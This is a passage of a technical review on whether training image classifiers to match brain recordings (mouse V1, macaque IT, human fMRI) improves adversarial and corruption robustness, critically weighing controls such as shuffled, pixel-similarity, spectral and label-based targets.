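### Why accuracy and robustness can disagree

An extra loss can change a network's accuracy without changing its adversarial robustness, or vice versa, because accuracy depends on which side of a decision boundary each image falls, while robustness depends on how far the image is from the boundary.

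Suppose images have two features. Feature A is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and feature B is 0 in every ordinary image. One classifier uses the score A and another uses A + 4B, and both answer "cat" when the score is positive. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the first classifier's score changes by at most ε, so it fails only when ε exceeds 1. The second classifier's score can change by up to 5ε, so it fails once ε exceeds 0.2. Both classifiers label every ordinary image correctly, because B is always 0 there, so we can't detect this difference in robustness by measuring accuracy on ordinary images.

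A generic constraint might improve accuracy by reducing overfitting and still leave the network sensitive to changes like B. A target that fits the images can also limit how much the layer's output changes between similar images, which affects robustness more directly. That would explain why shuffled responses reproduced nearly all of the accuracy gain under DCCA but less of the gain against weak attacks. A constraint can also improve robustness without improving accuracy, because it can make a network less sensitive to every change in the image, including those it needs to tell classes apart. Researchers therefore need to evaluate each control on the same measure as the claim it tests.

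### Matching the eigenvalue spectrum

Neither Federer and colleagues nor Pirlot and colleagues tested noise with the recordings' covariance or eigenvalue spectrum. Nassar and colleagues instead imposed a 1/n spectrum on the network itself. Their penalty compares each eigenvalue of a layer's activity, from the tenth onwards, with the value expected from a 1/n decline. Unlike a noise target, it doesn't specify which images should have similar representations, so training can arrange them to suit the task.

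On handwritten digits, the penalty made a network with one hidden layer more robust to both FGSM and 40-step PGD, without using any recordings during training. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, it helped only when applied to all three. A statistic of brain responses can therefore improve adversarial robustness by itself, at least on an easy task and in three training runs. But an input-gradient penalty protected the deeper networks better, and their spectra did not follow 1/n, so the brain-like spectrum is not necessary for robustness.

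A later paper, *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025), also links the spectrum to robustness. Ordinary training produced spectra whose tails declined more slowly than those produced by an alternative method called GAL, and the ordinarily trained networks were less robust. This comparison changed the whole training method, so it can't isolate the effect of the spectrum.

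Changing the spectrum can also make a network more brain-like by some measures. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) steered the spectrum of an image network without training on recordings in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. At the steepest spectra, macaque IT responses explained 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%, though the network predicted the IT responses less well. A closer match to the brain after co-training therefore doesn't prove that the network needed the recordings.

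The most thorough test of spectrum-matched noise is in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (Kapitonova and Ball, 2026), which trained networks to move a simulated arm while matching recordings from the motor cortex of three macaques. Kapitonova and Ball tried 40 regularization strengths for every target, with 100 seeds at each strength. Their loss was a form of canonical correlation analysis that adds a small constant to the variances, so the spectrum still had some influence.

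For recurrent networks matched to the second monkey, the median squared error on trained movements was 60.7 mm² without a target and 26.8 mm² with the recordings as the target. Noise with the same spectrum reduced the error to 53.0 mm², 23% of the improvement from the recordings, and shuffled recordings reduced it to 50.1 mm², or 31%. When Kapitonova and Ball added noise to the networks' sensory feedback, networks trained with the recordings again performed better than those trained with either control in all three animals.

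These results show that the spectrum alone does not always account for the benefit of neural data, though they concern reaching movements and noisy feedback rather than images and adversarial attacks. A target computed from the monkeys' recorded hand movements came much closer to matching the neural target. For the second monkey, it gave an error of 38.6 mm² and achieved 65% of the improvement. For the other two, it was not significantly worse than the neural target under noisy feedback.

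## Replacing the recordings with targets computed from images or theory

Shuffled responses and random numbers both remove the link between the target and the images. If they help a network less than the recordings do, the recordings may help because they come from the brain, or because any target related to the images would help. Synthetic targets separate these possibilities. Researchers compute them for the same images by a rule that uses no recordings, so the targets are still related to the images but contain no brain data.

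A target computed from pixels is an especially demanding version of this control. The classifier already receives every pixel, so the target adds no information about the images, only a rule about which images to treat alike. If training with that rule makes the classifier as robust as training with mouse responses does, that level of robustness doesn't require visual knowledge from cortex.

Neuroscience may still have suggested the rule, since researchers can notice a pattern in recordings and then train networks to follow it without using the recordings. When this works, it shows that the gain in robustness doesn't require further recordings, but it doesn't show that anyone would have found the rule without the original ones.

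### Mouse V1 and pixel similarity

In *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) investigated why the mouse target of Li and colleagues was useful. They refitted the denoising model to six scans and averaged the resulting similarity matrices. They then computed a second matrix from the photographs alone, using the cosine similarity of their mean-subtracted pixel values. The two matrices correlated at r = 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variance in the mouse target. In a short conference version, *Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization*, they remark that the correlation may not be surprising, since V1 is the first visual area in the cortex.

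The correlation of 0.83 is between pixel similarities and the denoising model's predictions, and the correlation with the measured neural similarities may be lower. On the repeated images, the model's similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.73. If both correlations held for the same images, the correlation between pixel similarities and measured similarities could be between 0.22 and 0.99. But the model's matrix is the relevant one for explaining the gain in robustness, because the classifier was trained on it.

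Attias and colleagues first used the plain pixel similarities as the target and otherwise copied the original set-up, with α = 10. The network became modestly more robust to Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack, but not to transferred FGSM, in which the attacker computes one-step perturbations on an untreated network and applies them to the treated one. The target helped against uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) only at high noise levels.

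The pixel-similarity matrix was therefore a poor substitute for the mouse target, even though the two correlated at 0.83. Attias and colleagues compared the matrices by eye and saw similar patterns, with more contrast in the mouse version. They inferred that V1 roughly preserves the structure of pixel similarities and amplifies it, so they decided to amplify the pixel similarities in the same way.

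### The thresholded target

The new target replaces each pixel similarity with one of three values, depending on a threshold Th between 0 and 1:

- 1 if the pixel similarity is above Th
- −1 if it is below −Th
- 0 otherwise

Four invented images of four pixels each show how the rule works. The last column subtracts each image's own mean.

| Image | Pixels | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 7, 3, 1 | 4, 2, −2, −4 |
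| 2 | 8, 8, 3, 1 | 3, 3, −2, −4 |
| 3 | 9, 3, 7, 1 | 4, −2, 2, −4 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 8, 8 | −3, −3, 3, 3 |

For images 1 and 2, the dot product of the centred values is 12 + 6 + 4 + 16 = 38, and the lengths are 6.32 and 6.16. The similarity is 38/(6.32 × 6.16), or about 0.97. The same calculation gives the similarities for the other pairs.

| Pair | Pixel similarity | Target, Th = 0.8 | Target, Th = 0.4 |
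|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.95 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.46 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.97 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the network should represent images 1 and 2 identically, image 4 as their opposite, and image 3 as unrelated to the rest.

At a threshold of 0.4, the target is inconsistent because images 1 and 3 should be identical, yet image 1 should be the opposite of image 4 while image 3 should be unrelated to it. Inconsistencies can also arise at 0.8 in a large set of photographs. If image B has a similarity of 0.85 to both A and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 0.45. Under the target, A and C should then both match B but be unrelated to each other. Training can reduce the mismatch with such a target but can't eliminate it.

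At a threshold of 0.8, most target similarities are probably 0. Each training step used 16 image pairs alongside 64 CIFAR-10 images, or about half a million pairs over 40 epochs. If the pixel similarities were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 4,000 of those pairs would have a target of 1 or −1. The thresholded target would then be close to the constant target that sets every similarity to 0.

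Those exceptions add a lot to the loss because it uses arctanh. How much they add depends on the small shift that keeps the targets away from exactly 1 and −1. A pair that the network represents as unrelated adds 14 to the loss if the shifted value is 0.999, and 53 if it is 0.999999. The size of the shift therefore works as an extra strength setting. Attias and colleagues note that this target doesn't need arctanh, and leaving it out would remove the problem.

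### How well it matched the mouse target

With Th = 0.8 and α = 10, the thresholded target made the network about as robust to Gaussian noise, transferred FGSM and the Boundary Attack as the mouse target did. The 2026 revision of the paper adds SimBA, an attack that tries small changes one direction at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the correct label. Neither target protected the network against SimBA.

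The result for noise makes sense because the noise changes the image only slightly. If the pixels of a grayscale CIFAR-10 image vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves a similarity of about 0.93 between the noisy image and the original. The network was trained to give the same representation to photographs with similarities above 0.8, so it should ignore noise of this size.

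Adversarial perturbations are far smaller than the differences between similar photographs. Under the same assumption, two photographs with a similarity of 0.8 differ by about 5 in L2, while the median perturbation that fooled the mouse-trained network in 2019 was 0.13. A network can give similar outputs for photographs 5 units apart even if its output changes sharply in some direction within 0.13 units of one of them, and the thresholded target does not directly constrain the network at that smaller scale.

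The attacks in the comparison were also weak. Transferred FGSM perturbations exploit the weaknesses of an untreated network, so training with any target offers some protection if it changes those weaknesses. The Boundary Attack normally ran for only 50 steps, although Attias and colleagues gave it 10,000 for a separate analysis of which spatial frequencies it exploits. After 50 steps, the score depends heavily on how quickly the attack progresses, and two networks with equal scores might differ after a full search. The shared failure against SimBA doesn't show that the targets work alike either, since a network with no defence would also fail.

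More importantly, all these attacks are black-box, so they don't use the treated network's gradients. Li and colleagues' evidence for the mouse target includes white-box attacks. The thresholded target may therefore explain the mouse target's effect on robustness to noise, but not all of its effect on robustness to adversarial perturbations. Running AutoAttack on both kinds of network would test this directly.

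For common corruptions, Attias and colleagues compared a network trained with the thresholded target to an untreated network and to three specialized defences from RobustBench. Its accuracy averaged over all 15 corruptions was higher than the untreated network's, though it didn't improve on some corruptions, and the specialized defences did better. The comparison didn't include the mouse target, so it doesn't show how mouse responses would have done.

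The tuning was also uneven. Attias and colleagues chose α and the threshold for their thresholded target partly by checking that robustness improved. They recommend choosing both on Gaussian noise, because the settings behaved consistently across attacks, but Gaussian noise is then no longer an independent test. When they compared the mouse target with plain pixel similarity, they used α = 10 for both, whereas Li and colleagues had used α = 20 in their main experiments and found that robustness to noise kept rising up to α = 32. If the later comparison with the thresholded target reused the same mouse-trained networks, the thresholded target may have matched a mouse target that could have performed better with a higher α. However, Attias and colleagues did not run an extensive sweep, so their own target might also improve with more tuning.

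They trained seven networks with the pixel targets and had five with the mouse target. With so few networks, a difference smaller than about 1.3 times the standard deviation between runs would not be significant in an ordinary t-test. "Similar" here means that the curves lie close together, so either kind of target could still have a modest advantage.

The method also works on other small-image tasks. It improved robustness when the matching images came from CIFAR-10 itself, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and it worked on colour images, on a ResNet-34 classifying CIFAR-100, and on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The best threshold was 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but 0.2 for digits matched to other digits. According to the conference version, the digit classifier lost no accuracy on clean images, while the CIFAR classifiers lost a little. None of these tasks uses images larger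 than 32 by 32 pixels, and the only neural target in the comparison came from one set of mouse V1 recordings. A pixel rule might be a much worse substitute for responses in IT, which depend less directly on pixels.

Even if the two targets performed equally well, they might change the network in different ways. To test this, researchers could check whether the two kinds of network fail on the same images, or train one network on both targets. If training on both helped no more than training on either alone, their effects would probably overlap. Researchers could also make the comparison fairer by thresholding the mouse similarities. Thresholding improved the pixel target, so it might also improve the mouse target, which might then outperform the pixel target again.

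### Which part of the target matters

The thresholded target mainly trains the network to bring lookalike images together and to make most other pairs unrelated. Attias and colleagues test parts of the target separately in their supplement. They trained ResNet-18 on grayscale CIFAR-10 with each version, using matching images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in turn and seven seeds per version. They report the results only as graphs, without numbers for how much each part contributes to the gain, and a misprint in the definition of one partial target makes the graphs harder to interpret.

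The logic of the test is still useful. Training only on pairs with a target of 1 teaches a network to ignore the differences between lookalikes. But the network could fully satisfy the matching loss by giving every image the same representation, and only the classification loss would prevent this. Training only on pairs with a target of 0 prevents that collapse but doesn't teach the network to represent lookalikes similarly.

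If the zeros alone reproduced most of the gain, the thresholded target would be little more than generic regularization, because a constant target assigns the same value to nearly every pair. If the gain depended on the ones, it would be image-specific. A second check would be to shuffle the thresholded matrix, keeping the same number of ones, zeros and minus ones, and any contradictions among them, but assigning them to the wrong photographs.

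### A target taken from a statistical rule

Researchers can also impose a property of the brain's responses on a network without specifying which images the network should represent similarly. The best-studied example comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), which reported that in mouse V1 the variance of the nth principal component of the responses is proportional to 1/n. The pattern persisted when the experimenters removed the correlations between pixels that natural photographs usually have, so it was not simply a result of those correlations.

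The paper also gave a mathematical reason to connect this rule with robustness. In a simplified version of the argument, images vary along d dimensions and successive components respond to finer and finer detail. The number of distinct patterns with frequencies up to k grows as kᵈ, so the nth component has a frequency of roughly n^(1/d). If its variance is n^(−α), where α is now the decay exponent rather than the regularization strength, its average squared slope is about n^(2/d − α). These squared slopes add up to a finite total only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d.

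Below that limit, a tiny change in the image can produce an unlimited change in the response of an infinitely large population. For large d the limit is close to 1, so a spectrum just steeper than 1/n spreads the responses over as many dimensions as possible while keeping them smooth.

Nassar and colleagues turned the rule into a penalty on a layer of N units with eigenvalues λₙ:

R = (β/N) Σ [(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)], summed from n = 10 to N.

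Here β sets the strength, and γₙ is a 1/n curve scaled to match the layer's tenth eigenvalue at n = 10. The sum starts at ten because the mouse spectrum followed the rule from about there. The second term makes the penalty larger for slow decay than for fast decay. An eigenvalue at twice the curve's value adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum, while an eigenvalue at half the curve's value adds 0.25.

They used α = 1 because they assumed that handwritten digits vary along many dimensions. If digits varied along only ten, the limit would be 1.2, and a 1/n spectrum would decay too slowly to meet it.

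In the digit experiments described earlier, the effect of the spectral penalty depended on which layers it was applied to. After Nassar and colleagues flattened the middle layer's spectrum in a fully connected network, restoring a 1/n tail in the last hidden layer did not repair the damage. In a convolutional network with an intact middle layer, applying the penalty to the last hidden layer alone helped, and applying it to the earlier layers as well added little. The spectral penalty protected the convolutional network better than the input-gradient penalty did against white noise, but not against adversarial attacks.

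These experiments compared networks trained toward a 1/n spectrum with networks trained without a spectral penalty, so they can't show that the brain's exponent is special. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* by imposing many different exponents. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of a layer's eigenvalues and penalized the difference between its slope and a chosen target.

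In most of the networks tested, the brain's spectral exponent of about 1 was not the best for robustness. In a fully connected digit classifier with one hidden layer, robustness to FGSM and PGD kept increasing as the spectrum got steeper, well past an exponent of 1. With three hidden layers, accuracy under attack was best with an exponent of about 2. A small convolutional network had no clear optimum on digits. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network was most accurate on clean images with exponents below 1 but most robust with exponents around 3.

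Gerum and colleagues suggest that a brain needs more dimensions because it handles many kinds of images and tasks, while their networks handled only one. This explanation is speculative, and their networks were small. Both studies used gradient-based attacks on networks with sigmoid or tanh units, whose outputs hardly change at extreme inputs. A penalty that pushed units towards those extremes could mask the gradients these attacks need, so the results need checking with an attack that uses no gradients.

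The 1/n rule has also changed since 2020. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) found that a broken power law, with a steeper exponent for later components than for early ones, describes mouse V1 better than 1/n. In an earlier version of the paper, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) explained that the original method underestimates the exponent when noise is high. When they reanalyzed the original recordings, they found that the later components decayed about 20% more steeply than 1/n and that ten components accounted for about 30% of the variance. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* found broken power laws in artificial networks too, so a penalty with a single exponent may be too simple for either system. The steeper decay brings the mouse exponent closer to those that worked for Gerum and colleagues, but it is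 still well below 2 or 3.

### Robust networks as a source of targets

If robustness and a brain-like spectrum go together, networks made robust by other means should also have such a spectrum. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, without training any network on recordings. They estimated the spectrum of 166 neurons in macaque V1 and found an exponent close to 1, as in the mouse, though they cautioned that this may be too few neurons for a stable estimate. They then compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

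The adversarially trained versions had higher exponents throughout their layers, closer to the macaque spectrum but still far below 1. Across 40 networks, 14 of them trained for robustness, accuracy under attack correlated only weakly with the exponent (R = 0.362, or about 13% of the variance). The relationship also depended on the regression method used to choose the layer. Adversarial training came before the change in spectrum, so the result doesn't show that changing the spectrum would make a network robust.

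Accuracy under attack correlated much more strongly with how well a network's features predicted the macaque responses (R = 0.772), though part of this correlation could reflect the difference between the 14 robust networks and the 26 ordinary ones. The similarity matrix of an adversarially trained network could still be a strong synthetic target that uses no recordings. Li and colleagues had tried only an ordinary VGG-19, whose features may be fragile. Safarani and colleagues came closer to this control with their corruption-trained network, but they passed its features through a readout fitted to monkey neurons. Computing the target directly from the robust network would show whether the neurons were necessary. If networks trained on this target were more robust than those trained on the recordings, that would refute a brain-specific effect on that measure, though the robustness would come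 from the first network's compute-intensive training.

Targets can also come from a simulation of the visual system. *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Bansal and Kancharla) uses a computational model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and V1. The method steers the classifier's input gradients towards the image structures that this model emphasizes, and adds a separate term that rewards stability under noise. The noise term could improve robustness on its own, so the useful control is to keep it and replace the simulated nucleus with an ordinary edge detector.

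## Running the controls with inferior temporal cortex and human brain scans

Pixel similarities can partly replace recordings from mouse V1, but they should be a poorer substitute for recordings from areas further along the ventral stream. Photos of two dogs in different poses on different lawns may have few pixel-level similarities but can still evoke similar responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT). If recordings from such areas make a network more robust, pixel similarities are less likely to explain the gain.

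For these areas, category labels are the main easily obtained alternative to brain data, because the responses partly group images by the kind of object they show, and the images used to train classifiers already come with labels. The controls therefore have to separate what the brain data adds from what the labels could have supplied.

Three groups have trained networks on inferior temporal recordings or human brain scans and run shuffled controls. Two report clear gains in adversarial robustness. The third found small gains on a few common corruptions, but none with the loss that shuffling affected most.

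### Macaque IT and a very small attack

Dapello and colleagues started with CORnet-S, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, whose blocks are named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. They then trained it further, using a CKA loss to match its IT block to recordings from macaque IT. Because the recordings came from six monkeys, the researchers could measure the match on animals and images left out of training. This is a better check than most co-training studies have, because a network that had only memorized the training responses would not match a new monkey's responses to new images.

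As controls, they also trained networks on a matrix of random Gaussian numbers and on the IT matrix with its responses reassigned to the wrong images.

The adversarial test used white-box PGD with an L∞ limit of 1/1020. This is a quarter of one grey level on the 0 to 255 scale, so saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its original value. RobustBench's limit for ImageNet is 16 times larger.

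Such a weak attack makes sense for networks with no specific defence, because a stronger one could reduce all their accuracies to zero and hide any effect of the target. But a gain at 1/1020 shows only that a very fragile network has become somewhat less fragile.

Networks that matched held-out IT responses more closely were more robust, and their mistakes were more like people's. These improvements carried over to images in a different style, but not to object categories missing from the IT training images.

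If matching IT had taught the network to ignore the tiny changes an attacker exploits, the protection should have extended to any object. Perhaps the recordings covered too few objects for the network to learn a general rule, and Dapello and colleagues call for larger datasets. But the network may also have learned mainly how to arrange the categories it was shown, information that labels might supply.

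### What a pooled correlation can show

The correlation between IT similarity and robustness covers networks from all the training conditions, including the controls. A correlation pooled in this way can be strong even if IT similarity has no effect on robustness within any condition. Invented results for three networks per condition show how:

| Target | IT similarity | Accuracy under attack (%) |
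|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 | 11, 10, 9 |
| Shuffled IT | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 | 16, 15, 14 |
| Real IT | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 | 21, 20, 19 |

Across all nine networks, the correlation between similarity to IT and robustness is 0.92. Within each condition it is −1, so the network most like IT is the least robust. The pooled correlation comes entirely from differences between the conditions, and those include more than how closely the networks resemble IT.

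Harmful controls can also create such a correlation. If training on random targets lowered both a network's similarity to IT and its robustness, the two measures could correlate across networks even if training on real IT responses improved neither over the baseline. Comparing each condition's average with an untreated baseline is therefore more useful than the correlation. The correlation is better evidence that resembling IT matters if it also holds among networks that all trained on correctly paired responses.

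Even then, the effect may also run from robustness to brain-likeness, as the adversarially trained networks of Kong and colleagues suggest. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compared a large set of vision networks and found that adversarial robustness was the only measure of generalization that predicted how well they fitted neural responses to naturalistic images. Dapello and colleagues changed the target themselves, which gives them an advantage over these comparisons, but they lose some of that advantage by pooling the conditions.

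A network can also match IT well by a standard measure without being robust. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* describes an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version that predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. The difference appeared only when the researchers used each network to design images meant to raise or lower a neuron's firing by set amounts. The robust network's images controlled the neurons precisely. A similarity score computed on ordinary photographs can therefore miss the properties that matter under attack.

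### Seven areas of the human ventral stream

*Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examines whether later visual areas help more than earlier ones. It uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution fMRI scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. The main results come from one person's responses in seven areas: V1, V2, V4, two areas on the underside of the brain (VO and PHC), and two on its side (LO and TO).

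For each area, they trained a ResNet-18 on 8,859 photographs to predict the area's response. This network served as the denoising model. Its predictions provided a target for every image in the classification task, including images the person never saw.

The researchers trained a second ResNet-18 to name objects from 50 ImageNet categories, chosen to resemble the contents of the photographs shown in the scanner. They also trained the network so that a linear readout from its last layer would match the predicted brain response to the same image, using squared error as the matching loss.

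Under PGD, all seven brain-guided networks were more robust than the controls. The gains were smallest and about equal for V1 and V2, larger for V4, larger still for LO, VO and PHC, and largest for TO. The order was consistent under FGSM, AutoAttack and two L2 attacks, and it also appeared when the researchers reused the networks' features to write image captions. The AutoAttack results make gradient masking a less likely explanation than PGD results alone would. On CIFAR-100 the order remained, but the gains were smaller.

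The main plots divide each network's accuracy under attack by its own accuracy on clean images, which can make a weak classifier look more robust than a better one. A network that falls from 90% to 45% scores 50%, while one that falls from 80% to 44% scores 55% despite labelling fewer attacked images correctly. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also summarizes accuracy under attack without the division, and the guided networks still outperform the controls, which removes most of this concern. Results also varied very little across five training seeds.

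TO's first place is surprising because this area is best known for responding to motion. It also had the cleanest data. The noise ceiling, the share of variance in the scans that comes from the image rather than from measurement noise, averaged 43% in TO and between 29% and 32% in the other six areas. The network that predicted TO was also the most accurate of the seven. Cleaner data might therefore explain why TO ranked above the other late areas.

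Data quality is a weaker explanation for the difference between early and late areas. LO had a slightly lower noise ceiling than V1 (29% against 31%) but gave a larger gain. The exact order varied in three other people, but in all four the later areas gave larger gains than V1 and V2, even when the V1 and V2 data were cleaner.

Shao and colleagues also compared the guided networks with five networks trained with strong weight decay, chosen so that their loss changed about as smoothly around each image. The guided networks were better at resisting attacks computed on the untreated network. But transferred attacks work best on networks that resemble the one they were computed on, and the weight-decay networks resembled the untreated network much more closely. The result shows that guidance and weight decay change a network in different ways, but not that guidance would protect a network better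 than a stronger regularizer, such as the input-gradient penalty, under a white-box attack.

### What the random and shuffled targets rule out

The 2024 study included a control that the mouse and macaque V1 studies lacked. Its "Random" target came from an untrained ResNet-18 with the same architecture as the brain predictors, so it depended on the image but contained no brain data. This target did not improve robustness.

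Shao and colleagues' results suggest that this control did not fail simply because its target had no influence on the classifier. When they compared how the networks represented a common set of photographs, the other three controls closely resembled one another and the weight-decay networks, but the Random network did not. Its target had changed the representation without making the network robust, so the predictor's architecture is probably not enough to explain the gains.

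The shuffled controls are weaker than they look. The researchers gave correctly trained V1 and TO predictors different images from the ones the classifier was processing. If the mismatch changed from step to step, as the description suggests, the classifier could not even memorize the wrong pairs.

As with the shuffled macaque V1 responses, the readout could deal with a meaningless target by predicting the same average response for every image. The rest of the network would then train almost as if the target weren't there, which fits the finding that the networks trained on shuffled data remained similar to the untreated one.

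The method therefore almost guaranteed that shuffled data would produce no gain. This result rules out an effect of merely attaching a readout, but it provides little evidence about whether a stronger generic constraint would have helped. Li and colleagues' shuffled mouse target, which had no readout to absorb it, reproduced about half of the adversarial gain.

The 2026 study describes the Random target as unstructured noise, but in 2024 it was described as an untrained network. If the later description is correct, the control is much less informative, because a readout alone can fit pure noise as easily as shuffled responses.

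Shao and colleagues conclude from these controls, and from how the gains grow along the stream, that the benefit comes from "information uniquely encoded in ventral stream representations". The word "uniquely" goes too far because the controls compare the brain predictors only with untrained or mismatched targets. None uses a network trained to extract something meaningful from the photographs without brain data.

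### Coarse geometry is enough for part of the effect

The 2025 revision of the same study, retitled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, narrows down what the network needs to learn by examining category manifolds. A category manifold is the set of response patterns that a brain area or network layer produces for images of one category. If the patterns for dogs and for cars form compact groups with a clear gap between them, a simple linear rule can tell the two categories apart.

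These groups became more compact and easier to separate along the human ventral stream. The guided networks acquired the same properties, which predicted how much robustness each network gained.

The researchers then tried "manifold guidance", which trains the network to match the geometry of the categories but not the response to each image. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session calls this alignment at the level of category manifolds. This coarser target qualitatively reproduced the pattern of larger gains from later areas, but the full responses may still contribute to the size of the gains.

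A short calculation shows why compact, well-separated groups could help against attacks. Suppose a layer represents two categories as groups whose centres are a distance D apart, and no image lies further than r from its own centre. A classifier that picks the nearer centre has its boundary halfway between them, so every image is at least D/2 − r from the boundary. If changing the image by one unit of L2 distance moves the layer's output by at most K, the smallest perturbation that could change the label is at least

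(D/2 − r)/K.

With D = 10, r = 3 and K = 20, this guaranteed distance is 0.1. Shrinking the groups to r = 2 raises it to 0.15. If the layer instead doubles all its outputs, D, r and K all double and the guaranteed distance stays at 0.1.

Separating the categories therefore protects a network only if it does not also make the layer more sensitive. Ordinary classifiers separate clean images well but are still easy to fool, which suggests that K is usually the problem. The guided networks' smoother loss surfaces suggest that K may have fallen too, at least near the images tested.

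### Could category labels supply the geometry?

Manifold guidance needs category labels to decide which brain responses belong together, so labels are already part of the target. They would also be the easiest replacement for it. A target built from labels alone could give two images a similarity of 1 if they show the same kind of object and 0 if they don't, which would describe perfectly compact groups.

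Two findings make this explanation plausible. The gains that Dapello and colleagues found did not extend to new categories. Shao and colleagues found that all their networks, including the unguided baseline, resembled TO more than they resembled V1 or V4. They suggest that this may reflect clustering by category, which training on labels encourages anyway.

The gains grow along the stream, which is evidence that labels alone don't explain them. All seven areas responded to the same photographs, so the category labels were the same for V1 as for TO, and the difference in gains must come from the responses. But the relevant difference may only be how clearly each area separates the categories. If so, V1 would be a blurred version of the label target and TO a sharper one, and a target made from labels alone should help more than any brain area. If it helped less, the way the brain arranges categories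 or individual images would have to matter.

A more basic objection is that every classifier already trains on labels and remains fragile. But the extra target could still help, because it may cover different images, act on a different layer, or record how categories are related. Under ordinary labels, a dog is no closer to a cat than to a lorry, while IT may respond similarly to the two animals.

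Evidence suggests that training on category labels alone would not reproduce the brain's geometry exactly. Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, found that networks had become worse models of IT as they became better at classification. If labels alone gave a network IT's geometry, the most accurate classifiers should resemble IT best.

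St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, studied how well a simple classifier could learn categories from a few examples of brain activity. Brain areas that supported better classification had category centres further apart. In most network layers, better classification came instead from spreading each category over more dimensions. A target copied from an ordinary network might therefore separate the categories well, but in a different way from the brain.

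Colin Conwell and Michael Bonner reached a related conclusion in the same Vision Sciences Society session, after comparing more than 1,200 networks with human brain scans. One measure of how distinct categories were, relative to the variation within them, predicted a network's match to the brain better than its accuracy did. They suggest that the ventral stream supplies features for recognizing objects instead of doing the final classification. If so, labels would leave out much of the information the brain provides, but that information may not be what makes a network robust.

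A set of intermediate targets would separate these possibilities:

| Target | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Which images share a category | All brain data |
| Average brain response for each category | The brain's distances between categories | Differences among images in a category |
| The same averages, given to the wrong categories | The overall arrangement of the averages | Which category belongs where |
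| Another network's category averages | Relations between categories learned without brain data | The brain's own arrangement |

If the category averages from the brain worked as well as the full responses, the gain would not depend on how the brain distinguishes one dog from another. If averages from another network worked equally well, the gain would not require brain data. The third target is a category-level shuffle, so it can do harm for the same reasons as any other shuffle.

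The label control is easy to run with Shao and colleagues' method because their photographs come from MSCOCO, which already lists the objects in each picture. Researchers could train the same ResNet-18 on the same 8,859 photographs to predict those lists instead of brain responses, then use its outputs as the target and keep the rest of the training the same. The photographs also have written captions, which a language model could turn into a target that records finer relations than labels do. Models given only such captions accurately predict responses in high-level visual areas.

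Features from another vision network are a third candidate. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that nine networks, with 8 to 201 layers, all predicted the geometry of human IT well after training and fitting. An adversarially trained network would be the most demanding choice. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares such networks with macaque IT neurons under attack and suggests that the neurons may be no more robust than the networks' units. If so, such a network could pass on at least as much robustness as IT recordings, though training it takes a lot of computing.

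### Three areas, three losses and a misleading control

Jain and colleagues simultaneously matched the V1, V4 and IT blocks of CORnet-Z, a small network, to recordings from those brain areas. The V1 data covered 166 neurons and 7,250 images. The V4 data came from 88 recording sites and used the same 3,200 images as the IT data. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on 19 common corruptions, but not on adversarial attacks.

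They tried DCCA, InfoNCE and VICReg with ten seeds each. For each loss they chose the regularization strength that gave the best accuracy on clean validation images. They then repeated the training with shuffled recordings.

| Loss | Significant gains over the baseline | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Contrast, saturation, fog, frost | Worse on 9 of 19 corruptions |
| InfoNCE | Contrast | No detectable effect |
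| DCCA | None | Much worse on all 19 |

(The abstract credits InfoNCE with two gains, but the results list only contrast.)

With DCCA, the networks trained on real recordings were not significantly more accurate than the baseline on any corruption. Averaged over all the corruptions, they were clearly more accurate than the networks trained on shuffled recordings (t = 5.64, p = 0.0003), but this was because shuffling had made the network worse. Correct pairing had brought little or no benefit. A comparison with the shuffled control alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the monkey data had made the network robust.

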